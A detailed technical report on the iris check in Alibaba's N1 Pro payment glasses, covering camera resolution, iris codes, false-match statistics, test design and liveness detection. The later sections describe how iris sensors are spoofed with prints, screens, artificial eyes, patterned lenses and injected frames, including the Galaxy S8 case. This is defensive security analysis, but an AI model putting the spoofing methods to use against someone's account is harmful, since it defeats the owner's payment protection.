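or 1.7 pixels in a picture with 10 pixels per millimetre. By fitting a curve to the whole edge of the pupil, software can find its centre to within a fraction of a pixel. Blur hardly matters as long as it is even, because it softens the edge equally on all sides and leaves the centre where it was. The same blur would wipe out the fine texture that distinguishes one iris from another.

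智东西 reports that the N1 Pro also combines iris features from several frames of live video and corrects for the position and angle of both eyes. Combining frames should help because a lash that covers part of the iris in one frame may have moved by the next, and random noise averages out. In the simplest case, averaging four frames halves the noise. Combining frames can't remove a fault that all the frames share, such as poor focus or a fixed reflection.

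Correcting for angle means stretching the ellipse back into a circle, and eye tracking helps with this. At a viewing angle of 45 degrees, an error of one degree would make the corrected iris only about 2% too wide or too narrow. But stretching can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. 智东西 attributes these features to the launch presentation or describes them without a test, so they too are claims by the maker.

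It isn't certain that one camera handles both eye tracking and iris recognition. RFID世界网 presents iris payment as a benefit of the eye-tracking module, which suggests a shared camera, but 定焦One describes eye tracking as working together with an iris verification system. A shared camera seems likelier in a frame this small because it would save space and power.

### How many pixels cover the iris

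None of these reports gives the camera's resolution. A small eye camera might have 400 pixels across and photograph an area 40 millimetres wide. That would give 10 pixels per millimetre, so an iris 12 millimetres wide would span 120 pixels.

The 120 pixels in this example are the minimum that the current standard for iris images, ISO/IEC 19794-6, recommends. Quinn and colleagues note that the previous version recommended 20 pixels per millimetre, which would be 240 across this iris. The example also falls short of MOSIP's 150 pixels for later checks and its 210 for registration. The iris would be 120 pixels wide only if photographed from the front. From 45 degrees, it would be about 85 pixels wide in the narrowed direction, or 7 per millimetre.

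The module's size would allow a better result. With pixels 2.2 micrometres wide, a plausible size for a small sensor, a row of 400 is 0.88 millimetres long. No real sensor could fill the module's entire 1.7 millimetres, but one that did would have about 770 pixels across and put 231 on the iris. The designer can also narrow the view. If the view is 30 millimetres wide, a sensor 400 pixels across puts 160 on the iris, but a slipping frame is then more likely to move the eye out of the picture.

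The standard also recommends that the camera keep at least 60% of the contrast in a pattern of two light and dark line pairs per millimetre. An image with plenty of pixels can still fail this test if the lens blurs it.

Quinn and colleagues tested the effect of low resolution by shrinking registered iris pictures step by step and comparing them with full-size ones. The recognition programs could still match pictures of the same iris until it was about 40 pixels wide, but they began to get worse at telling different irises apart at about 128 pixels. One program accepted the wrong person about 20 times as often at 28 pixels as at 128. At 120 pixels the loss of accuracy would probably be small, though the thresholds may differ in infrared because the researchers used visible light. An owner whose glasses had a poor camera might not notice the higher risk of accepting a stranger, because the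 owner's own payments would still go through.

### Tests with headset cameras

The best public evidence comes from virtual-reality headsets, which also photograph the eye from the side. Mi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ImmerIris*, used a Skyworth headset to take infrared pictures of 640 by 640 pixels of 546 people, all Asian adults aged 20 to 40. (The summary of the 2026 CVPR conference version gives 564 people, but the image counts in the original paper match 546 exactly.) Each person looked at nine points in turn while the screen went through 11 levels of brightness. The researchers discarded about 7% of the pictures because software couldn't find the iris, and another 4,052 after looking at them. Of the nearly 500,000 that remained, about 42% had at least one defect, such as a drooping eyelid, a reflection or blur.

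They trained recognition programs on 380 of the people and tested them on the other 166. The table gives the false non-match rate with the threshold set to accept one wrong person in 100,000. Each figure is for whichever program did best.

| Condition | Left eye | Right eye | Both eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gaze, good pictures | 5.5% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Same gaze, defects allowed | 15.2% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
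| Different gaze, good pictures | 38.9% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| Any gaze, defects allowed | 49.9% | 49.6% | 38.4% |

Changes of gaze raised the rate most, by an average of 37 percentage points over the easiest condition across the programs, compared with about 9 for eyelids and lashes. Avoiding extreme angles helped only a little. When Mi and colleagues left out the points that made an eye turn furthest towards the nose, the best program still rejected 45% of left-eye and 41% of right-eye comparisons. Using both eyes helped much more when the gaze varied. The system then accepts only if both eyes match, so each eye can have a looser threshold for the same overall risk.

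Ordinary iris software can't be used unchanged in a headset. Programs trained on frontal pictures from a conventional scanner wrongly rejected at least 85% of genuine comparisons in the hardest condition. Most of these programs first unwrap the ring of the iris into a flat strip, and the researchers found that this step often fails when the eye is seen at an angle or partly covered. In most cases, the researchers got better results by skipping this step and giving a neural network a cropped picture of the eye. But their network had no clear advantage over the other programs when the gaze changed.

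The N1 Pro could do better than these figures because it combines several pictures, while the study compared single ones. A shopper who looks straight ahead both when registering and when paying would get results closer to the first two rows of the table. One who looks down at a terminal on a counter may get results closer to the third. The headset could show its wearers a point to look at, but the N1 Pro has no display. The N1 Pro could instead use voice prompts to direct the wearer's gaze, store several gaze directions at registration, or use its eye tracking to pick frames with the right gaze. All three seem feasible, but the launch reports don't mention any of them.

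The N1 Pro is also open to the sun and rests on the nose and ears, whereas a headset shuts out daylight and is strapped in place. *VRBiom*, a set of 900 infrared eye videos from the Swiss research institute Idiap, comes closer to the conditions of glasses in some respects. Its images are only 400 by 400 pixels, half the recordings show people wearing glasses, and the eyes are steady, moving or half closed. But it covers just 25 people, far too few to measure rare errors, and its cameras were also inside a headset.

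An owner can test part of this at home by registering their iris indoors and then trying the iris check in sunlight, while looking down, and with the glasses slightly out of place. This would show only how often the glasses reject their owner.

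## Matching the iris and testing the one-in-a-million claim

Alibaba says the N1 Pro's iris check has a false match rate below one in a million. The figure is plausible, because the best iris programs do better with pictures from dedicated scanners. But neither Alibaba nor Ant appears to have published the test behind it, or how often the glasses reject their owner.

### Turning the iris into a code

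John Daugman, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, developed the classic method for comparing irises. In *How Iris Recognition Works*, Daugman (2004) wrote that every iris system used commercially up to then ran on these algorithms. Many newer systems use neural networks, but Daugman's method is easier to follow and shows where a figure like one in a million can come from.

Once the software has found the edges of the pupil and the iris, it unrolls the ring between them into a rectangle. It gives each point an angle around the pupil and a distance r, which is 0 at the pupil's edge and 1 at the outer edge of the iris. A point halfway across the ring has r = 0.5 whether the pupil is wide or narrow and whether the eye is near or far. The method treats the iris as a rubber sheet that stretches evenly. The two edges don't need to share a centre, which helps because the pupil can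 be off-centre by as much as 15%.

The software then applies small filters called Gabor wavelets across the rectangle. Each filter is a patch of light and dark stripes that fades at its edges and spans 0.15 to 1.2 millimetres of the iris. The software measures how strongly the texture resembles the stripes (the amplitude) and how far it is shifted relative to them (the phase). It discards the amplitude, which depends heavily on lighting and the camera, and keeps the phase.

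The phase is an angle, and the software records only which quarter of the circle it falls in, using two bits (00, 01, 11 or 10, in order around the circle). Neighbouring quarters differ by one bit, so a small error in the phase changes at most one bit. The software does this 1,024 times, which gives a code of 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes. A mask of the same length marks the bits to ignore, either because an eyelid, lash or reflection covered that part of the iris or because the picture was too noisy there.

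### Comparing two codes

To compare two irises, the software calculates the share of usable bits that differ, called the Hamming distance:

HD = ‖(code A ⊗ code B) ∩ mask A ∩ mask B‖ / ‖mask A ∩ mask B‖

The symbol ⊗ marks the positions where the codes differ, ∩ keeps only the positions that both masks allow, and the double bars count the remaining positions. Identical codes have a distance of 0. Codes from two different eyes should have a distance of about 0.5, because each pair of bits is as likely to agree as to differ.

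*Quick Primer*, a short guide to the method from the same university, gives an example with eight bits.

| | Bits | Differences from code A |
|---|---|---|
| Code A | 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 | |
| Code B | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 | 4 of 8 |
| Code B moved one place left | 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 2 of 8 |

The first comparison gives a distance of 0.5. A tilted head or crooked glasses would rotate the iris in the picture, so the software also shifts one code along the other, moving bits that fall off one end to the opposite end, and keeps the smallest distance. Shifting code B by one place reduces the distance to 0.25. If a lash had covered the fourth bit, the software would leave it out and count one difference in the remaining seven bits, a distance of 0.14.

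With only eight bits, 0.25 is weak evidence of a match, because two random codes would match at least that closely about one time in seven, even without any sliding. Chance matches that close are extremely rare with a full code. Comparing two full codes also takes very little computing. In Daugman's paper, a 300-megahertz processor made about 100,000 comparisons a second, and glasses checking one owner need only a few.

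### Where one in a million falls

The 2,048 bits aren't all independent, since a furrow that runs outwards from the pupil affects several of them. Daugman made 9.1 million comparisons between different eyes and found that the distances varied as if each comparison were 249 tosses of a fair coin. When he tried seven rotations of each pair, the smallest distance was 0.329. The largest distance in 7,070 comparisons between pictures of the same eye, usually from different cameras, was 0.327. A threshold of 0.328 would therefore have given no false matches or false rejections on these pictures.

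The coin-toss model also predicts errors too rare to see in such a test. For two different eyes compared in a single position, the chance of a distance below a third is about 1 in 16 million. Trying seven rotations gives a stranger seven chances and raises this to about 1 in 2.3 million. At a threshold of 0.33, the predicted false match rate is 1 in 4 million. Each step of 0.01 changes the rate by a factor of six to nine, so at 0.34 it is about 1 in 700,000. A rate of one in a million therefore corresponds to a threshold just below 0.34, at which the system still accepts a person when a third of the bits are wrong.

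A much larger set of real data required a stricter threshold to keep false matches to one in a million. Daugman (2005), in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, compared 632,500 irises from border checks in the United Arab Emirates with one another. The false match rate was one in a million at a threshold of 0.317, where the 2004 model predicts roughly one in 50 million. However, *Quick Primer* reports that NIST confirmed the model's predictions in a trillion comparisons.

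Some of the gap may come from how the 2005 study scored its comparisons. It adjusted each distance for the number of bits compared, n, because a close match over a few bits is weaker evidence than a slightly worse one over many:

adjusted HD = 0.5 − (0.5 − HD) × √(n/911)

With 911 usable bits, a distance of 0.30 stays at 0.30. With 400, perhaps because a drooping eyelid covers much of the iris, the same distance becomes 0.37, which is too high to pass a threshold of 0.317. A threshold's error rate is therefore known only for the scoring method and kind of picture on which someone has measured it.

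### What neural networks change

A neural network can replace the filters, and sometimes the unrolling too. Developers train it on many pictures of eyes until it gives similar lists of numbers for pictures of the same iris and dissimilar lists for different irises. The system then compares two lists and accepts the person if the lists are similar enough.

The main attraction of AI for glasses is better iris matching on poor pictures. The trade news site Biometric Update reports in *NEC claims win in NIST iris biometrics accuracy test* that the Japanese company NEC used AI for this purpose.

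The disadvantage of a learned matcher is that no coin-toss model predicts how often two strangers' lists will look alike. With Daugman's codes, different eyes produce nearly the same spread of distances whatever the camera. *Searching for doppelgängers*, a study of that spread, points out that a threshold can therefore be translated directly into a false match probability. The maker of a learned matcher has to measure that probability, and do so again after retraining the network or changing the camera. The result may also vary between groups of people, especially if the training pictures included few people from some groups.

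Poor pictures can make false matches more likely. Daugman's method turns a badly blurred iris into nearly random bits, so blurred irises from different people look no more alike than sharp ones. NIST's test of shrunken pictures suggests that other programs may lack this protection.

Alibaba does not seem to have named the N1 Pro's iris-matching algorithm. 智东西 mentions chip-level security from Qualcomm, which protects the data but doesn't make the matching more accurate. 定焦One doesn't say whether JIIOV, which supplied the eye tracking, also made the iris matcher.

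Ant's earlier iris check for glasses compared more than 260 "biometric feature points", according to Biometric Update's *Ant unveils Alipay+ GlassPay smart glasses with iris biometric authentication*. That is close to Daugman's 249 coin tosses, but the points would be equally strong evidence only if they varied independently. The article gives no error rate for that system either, and the N1 Pro may use a different system.

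### The missing second rate

A false match rate is useful only alongside the false non-match rate at the same threshold. The table shows how much the false non-match rate can vary when the false match rate stays the same.

The false match figures come from Daugman's web page *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*. The rejection rates are rough estimates that assume a bell curve. For the first camera, which Daugman called sub-optimal, the distances between pictures of the same eye averaged 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.065. The second camera is hypothetical, with twice the average distance and the same standard deviation.

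| Threshold | False matches | Owner rejected, Daugman's camera | Owner rejected, hypothetical camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 in 4 million | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 0.32 | 1 in 26 million | 0.06% | 6.2% |
| 0.31 | 1 in 185 million | 0.10% | 8.3% |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 0.17% | 10.9% |
| 0.29 | 1 in 13 billion | 0.28% | 14.1% |

Both makers could advertise a false match rate of 1 in 4 million, even though one camera would reject its owner about once in 2,800 tries and the other about once in 22. Worse pictures push the distances between images of the same eye up towards 0.5, but hardly affect the distances between different eyes, which are already close to 0.5.

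For this reason, NIST says that a single number can't fully describe the accuracy of a system that searches for people, and the same is true of one that checks a claimed identity. NIST's face recognition tests report both rates. For example, Biometric Update reported that in one category, a program from the company Iris ID wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine comparisons when the false match rate was set at one in a million. Alibaba's claim includes only the false match rate.

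The headset study by Mi and colleagues gives some idea of what the N1 Pro's unpublished rejection rate could be. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the study's best rejection rates ranged from about 5% to about 50%, depending on the conditions. Tightening the threshold to one in a million could only increase them. Without a published rate, a buyer can't tell whether the N1 Pro does better.

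### How large a test would need to be

Suppose a tester makes n independent comparisons between different people and finds no false match. If the true false-match rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester needs about three million comparisons without a false match. If there is one false match, the tester needs about 4.7 million comparisons, and if there are two, about 6.3 million.

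If each person could take part in only one comparison, three million comparisons would require six million people. Testers avoid this by comparing everyone with everyone else. A group of N people forms N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 2,450 people are enough for

2,450 × 2,449 / 2 = 3,000,025 pairs.

But these pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in 2,449 of them. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a template that one stranger in 100 would match. The average false match rate would then be at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit Alibaba claims. Yet a random group of 2,450 would include no such person about 9% of the time, and the test could then find no false matches. Three million independent comparisons at that rate would produce 30 false matches on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in ten trillion. A sound test therefore needs more than 2,450 people, or an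 analysis that accounts for the overlap between pairs.

A maker can also measure the error rate at a looser threshold and extrapolate to a stricter one. Daugman did this for distances so small that none occurred in 200 billion comparisons. His extrapolation was reasonable because the coin-toss model closely fitted the rest of the data. For a new neural network, extrapolation would be much weaker evidence.

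The test images matter as much as the number of people tested. A one-in-a-million result from a desktop scanner is weak evidence of how well the N1 Pro works, because its eye camera has to cope with sunlight and a slipping frame. A useful test would use the glasses themselves on people of different ages and eye shapes. The results would include both error rates at the same threshold and how often the glasses failed to capture a usable image. If testers left out those failures, the false non-match rate would look better than what owners experience.

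### Attempts, eyes and searches

Even a well-tested false match rate can refer to different things. The table assumes a rate of exactly one in a million for one comparison of one eye and shows how the rest of the system changes a stranger's chance of being falsely matched.

| What the system allows | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Up to five attempts | at most 1 in 200,000 |
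| Either eye may match | about 1 in 500,000 |
| Both eyes must match | 1 in a trillion, if errors are independent |
| Search of 100 million records | almost certain, with about 100 expected |

Five attempts raise a stranger's chance of being accepted at most fivefold, and probably less, because a stranger whose iris differs clearly from the owner's will usually fail every time. If the glasses compared ten video frames separately and accepted the first match, a single look would give a stranger up to ten attempts without anyone noticing. 智东西 describes the N1 Pro as merging features from several frames, which suggests one comparison per look, but it doesn't say what the one-in-a-million figure refers to or how many failed looks the glasses allow.

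Requiring both eyes to match makes false matches much rarer. In Daugman's 2004 study, a person's left and right irises were as different as those of two strangers, so a stranger who matched one eye would be no more likely to match the other. Two checks that each accept one stranger in 1,000 would together accept one in a million. Alibaba could have reached its figure this way. If so, and if the glasses accepted one eye when the other was hard to see, they would accept one stranger in 1,000 in those cases. 智东西 reports that the system uses both eyes to correct for their position, but doesn't say whether both have to match.

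If the glasses wrongly reject each of the owner's eyes 5% of the time and those errors are independent, requiring both eyes to match raises the owner's rejection rate to 9.75%, while accepting either eye lowers it to 0.25%. Real systems gain less from a second eye because a blink or a sudden movement usually spoils both pictures. In an earlier NIST test, some programs missed fewer than 1.5% of people when matching one eye, and using both eyes halved the misses. If the errors had been independent, a second eye would have cut a 1.5% miss rate to about 0.02%.

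Searching 100 million records is far more demanding than checking one account. To keep the total chance of a false match at one in a million, each comparison would need a false-match rate of one in 100 trillion. On Daugman's 2005 scale, the threshold would have to fall from 0.317 to about 0.235. By the earlier estimate, that would raise the hypothetical camera's rejections from about 7% to 41%.

Daugman's software automatically tightens the match threshold as the database grows. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* therefore says that the often-quoted one in a million should be read as the false match rate for a whole search rather than for each comparison. Alibaba hasn't said which rate it means, but the two are the same if the glasses compare the wearer only with the owner's template.

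### Apple's figure and the NIST tests

Apple makes almost the same claim for Optic ID, the iris check in its Vision Pro headset. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, the chance that a random person could unlock the device is less than one in a million. Apple's claim is more precise than Alibaba's because Apple specifies who is trying and what counts as success. Apple also states that the device requires a passcode after five failed attempts. But the document doesn't include a false non-match rate for Optic ID or a description of the test.

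The same document shows that enrolling more templates makes a false match more likely. Apple puts the chance of a false match with Face ID, its face recognition system, at one in a million, or up to one in 500,000 if the user enrols two appearances. It also warns that false matches are more likely between twins. Iris recognition should do better with twins, because Daugman found that genetically identical eyes, including six pairs from twins, differed as much as unrelated ones. A neural network might still pick up features that twins share, so Alibaba would have to test this separately.

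NIST's current test, *IREX 10*, provides outside evidence about iris software. Developers submit programs that search for people among 500,000 others, using pictures the developers can't see. NIST sets the threshold so that 1% of searches for people who aren't in the database return a false match, then counts how often the program fails to find people who are in it.

Neurotechnology's *IREX 10 Evaluation* (2026), the leading developer's own summary, reports that in May its program ranked the right person first in 99.83% of searches using two eyes and 99.58% of searches using one. These figures can't be compared with Alibaba's because a match can rank first without passing a threshold.

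For a rough comparison, NIST reported in an earlier round, IREX IX, that the most accurate program, using both eyes, missed 0.67% of people in a database of 160,000 when one search in 1,000 returned a false match. If the false matches were spread evenly over the database, there would be about one in 160 million comparisons. Good software can therefore easily beat one in a million with pictures taken in the field.

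The quality of the glasses' pictures is the greater uncertainty. In IREX 10, discarding the worst 1% of searches removed almost 20% of the misses, and NIST presumes that the people in those pictures were blinking, moving or looking to the side. A camera in the rim of a pair of glasses will often capture all three.

### Certification and outside tests

Certification rules for phones and similar devices are less strict than one in a million, but they limit both false acceptances and false rejections. Google's rules for the strongest class of Android biometrics have long allowed up to one false acceptance in 50,000 attempts and required fewer than 10% false rejections. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, has used a limit of one in 10,000 for false acceptances and also limits false rejections. By the pair calculation above, about 250 people would be enough to test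 FIDO's false-acceptance limit, a tenth as many as Alibaba's figure requires. The launch reports don't mention either certification for the N1 Pro.

No outside test of the N1 Pro's iris matching seems to be public. Alibaba or Ant could submit their matching program to NIST, which accepts programs from any company free of charge. But NIST would run the program on NIST's own pictures and have it search a large database. In 2025 NIST was running only this kind of iris test, with no one-to-one track.

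A test closer to the product may come from China. *蚂蚁GPASS面向AI眼镜等新终端开放Agent底座* (2026), a 钛媒体 news item from the day after the covered glasses appeared in Shanghai, reports that Ant is working on evaluation standards with the Taier laboratory of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. It doesn't say whether the standards will cover iris matching or set a maximum error rate.

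## Rejecting copied eyes and stolen glasses

Testers measure a false match rate by comparing templates with other people's real eyes, so a rate of one in a million doesn't show how well the N1 Pro resists a deliberate copy of its owner's eye. A good copy has the owner's iris texture, so the matching software would probably accept it, and software that handles poor images better may accept it more readily. None of the launch reports lists the kinds of fake that Alibaba or Ant tried on the glasses, or how many were accepted.

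### Matching and liveness

A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive a biometric sensor with a copy, and liveness detection checks for such attacks. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, treats whether a sample matches the stored record and whether it comes from a live person as separate decisions. A payment should go through only if the eye passes both checks.

Suppose a copy matches the owner's template 80% of the time and passes the liveness check 10% of the time. If the two results are independent, the copy succeeds in 8% of attempts. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.92<sup>5</sup>, or about 34%. The same glasses could still have a false match rate of one in a million.

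Liveness checks also reject some real eyes. If the matcher rejects the owner 5% of the time and the liveness check another 1%, the glasses reject the owner about 6% of the time. A maker can therefore make the glasses more pleasant to use by loosening the liveness check, and buyers won't notice the lost security.

### Kinds of fake and the defences against them

The simplest fakes are a printed picture of an eye and a picture on a phone screen. The FIDO Alliance's rules, which Schuckers reproduces, put both in the lowest of three levels, for attacks that a layperson could prepare in under a day. Artificial eyes and videos of a blinking eye belong to the middle level, for attacks that take some skill and up to a week. The top level includes a contact lens or prosthetic eye with a particular person's iris pattern. Making one takes experts more than a week and requires a high-quality infrared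 picture of the iris.

An ordinary patterned contact lens from a shop hides the wearer's iris but doesn't imitate anyone else's. It might therefore help someone avoid a watch list, but it would hardly help a thief pay from a stranger's account.

Checking that the pupil narrows in brighter light is a good defence against prints, because a printed pupil stays the same size. The N1 Pro's invisible infrared lamp can't trigger this response, and the glasses have no display to brighten. They would need a small visible light, or they could detect the slight changes in size that a living pupil constantly makes. In strong sunlight the pupil is already small and has little room to narrow.

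Reflections help detect flat fakes. The cornea, the clear front of the eye, is wet and curved, so it reflects a lamp as a small bright spot in a predictable place. If the glasses switch between two lamps, the spot should move to match. Paper doesn't reflect light this way. An ordinary phone screen also gives off very little near infrared, so a camera that filters out visible light records a mostly dark rectangle.

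An eye's depth is harder to imitate. The iris lies a few millimetres behind the front of the cornea, so when a real eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to the lamp's reflection. Many eye trackers calculate gaze from this shift. The N1 Pro's eye camera could probably use it to reject a flat picture, though the launch reports don't mention such a check.

A system can detect a still picture by checking for movement across frames, since a living eye blinks and makes tiny jumps even when the wearer stares at one point. A video contains the same movements, so the system has to prompt the wearer to do something the attacker couldn't have recorded in advance, such as glance left and then blink twice. The N1 Pro already recognises deliberate blinks as commands and can speak to its wearer, so it has the parts for this check, though the extra step would slow down payment.

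An artificial eye can have the right shape and reflections, but its pupil doesn't respond to light. A patterned contact lens is harder to detect because the living eye behind it has a working pupil and moves naturally. Software has to look for signs of the lens, such as printed dots or a texture that stays the same when the pupil widens.

An attacker who feeds in false data behind the camera avoids all these optical checks. The defence is a trusted link between camera and processor. The two share a secret key, which the camera uses to calculate a short code from the contents of each frame. It sends the code with the frame, and the processor recalculates it and discards any frame whose code doesn't match. A fresh random number in each exchange prevents anyone from replaying old frames. Random challenges also help. Schuckers gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which randomly varies the order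 of its flat pictures and depth maps. In June 2026 the international standard for detecting injected data was still under development.

### The Galaxy S8

Samsung's Galaxy S8 phone is the best-known case of a copied iris defeating a consumer product. Samsung had told customers that iris patterns were "virtually impossible to replicate", according to *Samsung Galaxy S8 iris scanner tricked by photo, contact lens*. About a month after the phone's release, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, published a video of the phone unlocking for a dummy eye based on a photograph of the owner. The phone was by far the most expensive item in the demonstration, according to the club's statement of 23 May 2017, *Chaos Computer Clubs breaks iris recognition system of the Samsung Galaxy S8* (46halbe, 2017).

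The club conceded that the scanner might barely keep out complete strangers, but said anyone with a suitable photograph of the owner could unlock the phone. One of its members had earlier shown that such a photograph could be taken from several metres away. Its spokesman, Dirk Engling, recommended a PIN instead, especially for payments, because Samsung planned to connect the iris check to Samsung Pay.

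Samsung said the next day that it was looking into the claim (*Samsung investigating Galaxy S8 'iris hack'*, 2017). In a fuller reply, included in Android Authority's *Watch a group of hackers trick Galaxy S8’s iris scanner* (2017), the company said it was aware of the issue, had tested the scanner rigorously, including against images of irises, and would respond quickly to any vulnerability. It didn't dispute the video or give any test results.

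Android Authority thought a real attack unlikely, since a thief would need both the phone and a good picture of its owner. That is reasonable if the thief is a pickpocket, but less so if the thief is a flatmate, a colleague or a relative. The video proved that the attack was possible but didn't establish how often it would work. The S8's failure shows that a large company's assurance of rigorous testing is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the N1 Pro has the same weakness, because the glasses have different hardware and analyse live video.

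### The latest open competition

LivDet-Iris is a series of public competitions in detecting fake irises. The 2025 edition, the sixth, had two parts, according to the International Association for Pattern Recognition's *Competitions* page. In the first, the organisers ran the entrants' software on a large set of infrared pictures of real and fake eyes. In the second, they tested complete iris scanners with physical fakes. They wanted to know how well entrants detected kinds of fake they hadn't been told about, and whether programs trained on older pictures could detect newly made contact lenses.

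Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* describes the three tasks in the software part. The first used pictures from PayEye, which sells iris payment, and included paper prints, e-book readers and doll eyes. The second used software-altered pictures, for instance blends of two people's irises. The third used modern patterned lenses. The German company Dermalog won all three against half a dozen university teams, and its program was 99.99% accurate at catching the lenses.

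The organisers concluded that the best software could now detect advanced contact lenses, but that the payment task and the altered pictures remained difficult. The payment task is the closest to what the N1 Pro does, but Biometric Update doesn't report how often the software in that task accepted fakes or refused real eyes.

Dermalog was also the only company to enter a complete scanner. According to the winner's press release (DERMALOG, 2025), the scanner accepted every real user and rejected "nearly all" the fakes. The release doesn't include the number of attempts or the number of fakes accepted, so "nearly all" could mean that one fake in 1,000 succeeded or one in 20, which is a big difference for a payment system.

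Earlier editions of the competition did publish both rates, which show how strongly the results depend on the fakes used. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (Czajka and Bowyer, 2018) reports that the best 2013 entry accepted 9.98% of fakes and refused 12.18% of real eyes. In 2015 the best rates were 5.48% for fakes accepted and 1.68% for real eyes refused. Both competitions used prints and patterned lenses, and the 2013 prints had all previously fooled a commercial scanner. The 2020 edition added screens, artificial eyes and the eyes of dead people. Its winner refused only 0.46% of real eyes but accepted 59.1% of fakes. Biometric Update attributed the weaker results to the harder test in *Competition results show iris biometric liveness detection a work in progress*. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2023) reports that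 the organisers tested eight programs on seven kinds of fake in 2023, but nobody entered a complete scanner.

### Fakes the software has never seen

Software that learns from examples detects the kinds of fake it was trained on far better than new kinds. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 20,000 pictures that included every kind of fake in the test. With the threshold set to reject 1% of real eyes, the network accepted 0.68% of the fakes. They then trained networks with one kind of fake left out and tested them on that kind, repeating each experiment 12 times.

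They also tried guiding the training with records of where people looked when judging the same pictures. The table shows the share of fakes accepted with ordinary training and with the best guided method, again with 1% of real eyes refused.

| Kind left out of training | Ordinary training | Guided by human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Printed iris | 55% | 19% |
| Print of an eye wearing a patterned lens | 23% | 39% |
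| Patterned contact lens | 92% | 86% |
| Artificial eye | 99% | 63% |
| Computer-generated iris | 98% | 84% |
| Diseased eye | 94% | 90% |
| Eye of a dead person | 83% | 89% |
| Average | 78% | 67% |

The fall from near-perfect detection to these figures probably exaggerates how much harder it is to detect a kind of fake that was missing from the training data. The networks in the table appear to have been trained on only 765 pictures, so some of the errors may come from too few examples. Even so, a network that was trained without artificial eyes and accepts 99% of them offers almost no protection against them.

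Larger general-purpose vision models don't solve the problem. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models for Open Set Iris* and found that they coped fairly well with pictures from similar sensors but not with new kinds of fake. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that this is because developers train such models to ignore noise and small changes in texture. This helps the models recognise objects, but the traces of a fake are often in those small details. Adapting the models to the task often made them worse at detecting new fakes.

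Another approach is to train a detector only on real eyes and have it reject whatever looks unusual, so the developer doesn't have to predict the next kind of fake. Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Diff-IrisPAD* on more than 125,000 pictures with eight kinds of attack. The average of the error rates for accepting fakes and refusing real eyes was 30.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

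All three studies tested software that judges pictures. The N1 Pro could do better by using its lamp, live video and data on the wearer's gaze, but only a test of the finished glasses could show whether it does.

### Ant's feature points, and a test that would count

Ant International made more specific promises for its earlier system, which it announced with the glasses makers Xiaomi and Meizu. Ant International (2025) said in its press release that the system compares over 260 feature points and uses liveness detection to counter photos, videos and 3D masks. It also said iris recognition resists fakes because an iris has more distinguishing points than a face or a fingerprint.

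More independent points make a stranger's iris less likely to match by chance, but a copy of the owner's iris reproduces those points too. The head of the company that made the Galaxy S8's scanner had said it could register up to 200 features from one iris, according to Android Authority, and the dummy eye still unlocked the phone. A system that relies on very fine detail may help somewhat by requiring a sharper copy. But you can't tell from the number of points how fine the detail is, and the small camera in a pair of glasses limits how much detail the system can require.

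The list of attacks is also odd for an iris check. It includes 3D masks, which imitate a face, but omits artificial eyes, the nearest equivalent for an iris, as well as contact lenses and injected data. The release gives no test results for the attacks it names.

A laboratory test could support such claims. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) gives an example, although it concerns a face check rather than an iris check. iBeta made 150 attempts with each of five kinds of fake, and none of the 750 attempts succeeded. The letter names the device and software version, and refers readers to the full report for the share of real users refused.

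By the 3/n rule, no successes in 150 attempts means that the true acceptance rate for that kind of fake is probably below 2%. That limit is useful, but it is far above one in a million. At exactly 2%, a thief with five independent attempts would have almost a 10% chance of success. Pooling all 750 attempts would lower the limit to 0.4%, but only if the five kinds of fake were equally hard to detect.

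A good report on the N1 Pro would therefore give the acceptance rate for each kind of fake separately. If four kinds never worked and a fifth worked half the time, the average would be only 10%, but an attacker would choose the fifth. As with matching, the test should use the finished glasses and report both kinds of error at the same setting. It should also include fakes the developers hadn't seen.

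### Stolen glasses and unwilling owners

Someone who steals locked glasses has to pass the iris check or find a way around it. If Alibaba's figure is right, a random thief's own eye is very unlikely to match. A copy of the owner's iris is the greater danger, and the thief can try it with no shop assistant or border guard watching. A limit on failed attempts, like the one on Apple's headset, would help.

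Ways around the iris check matter as much as the check itself. If the glasses fall back on a short PIN when they can't read the eye, a thief can try to guess the PIN. If the thief could register a new iris without the owner's Alipay password, they wouldn't need to copy the owner's iris.

Whether a thief can pay with glasses taken while unlocked depends on when the glasses check the wearer's iris. Sina Tech reported in September that wearing them is enough to verify identity. This could mean that the glasses read the iris at every payment, in which case a thief would gain little by snatching them. It could also mean that they check once, when the owner puts them on, and then stay unlocked, in which case they need to lock as soon as they leave the owner's face. The N1 Pro's eye camera and the pulse sensor in its nose pad could both detect removal, but the launch reports don't describe a lock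 of this kind. An owner can test for one by making a small payment, handing the glasses to a friend and seeing whether the friend can make another.

A sleeping owner still has a living iris, so liveness detection alone wouldn't stop someone who put the glasses on the owner and lifted an eyelid. The glasses should also require a sign of attention, such as looking at a particular point or blinking on request. Eye tracking makes this fairly easy to build.

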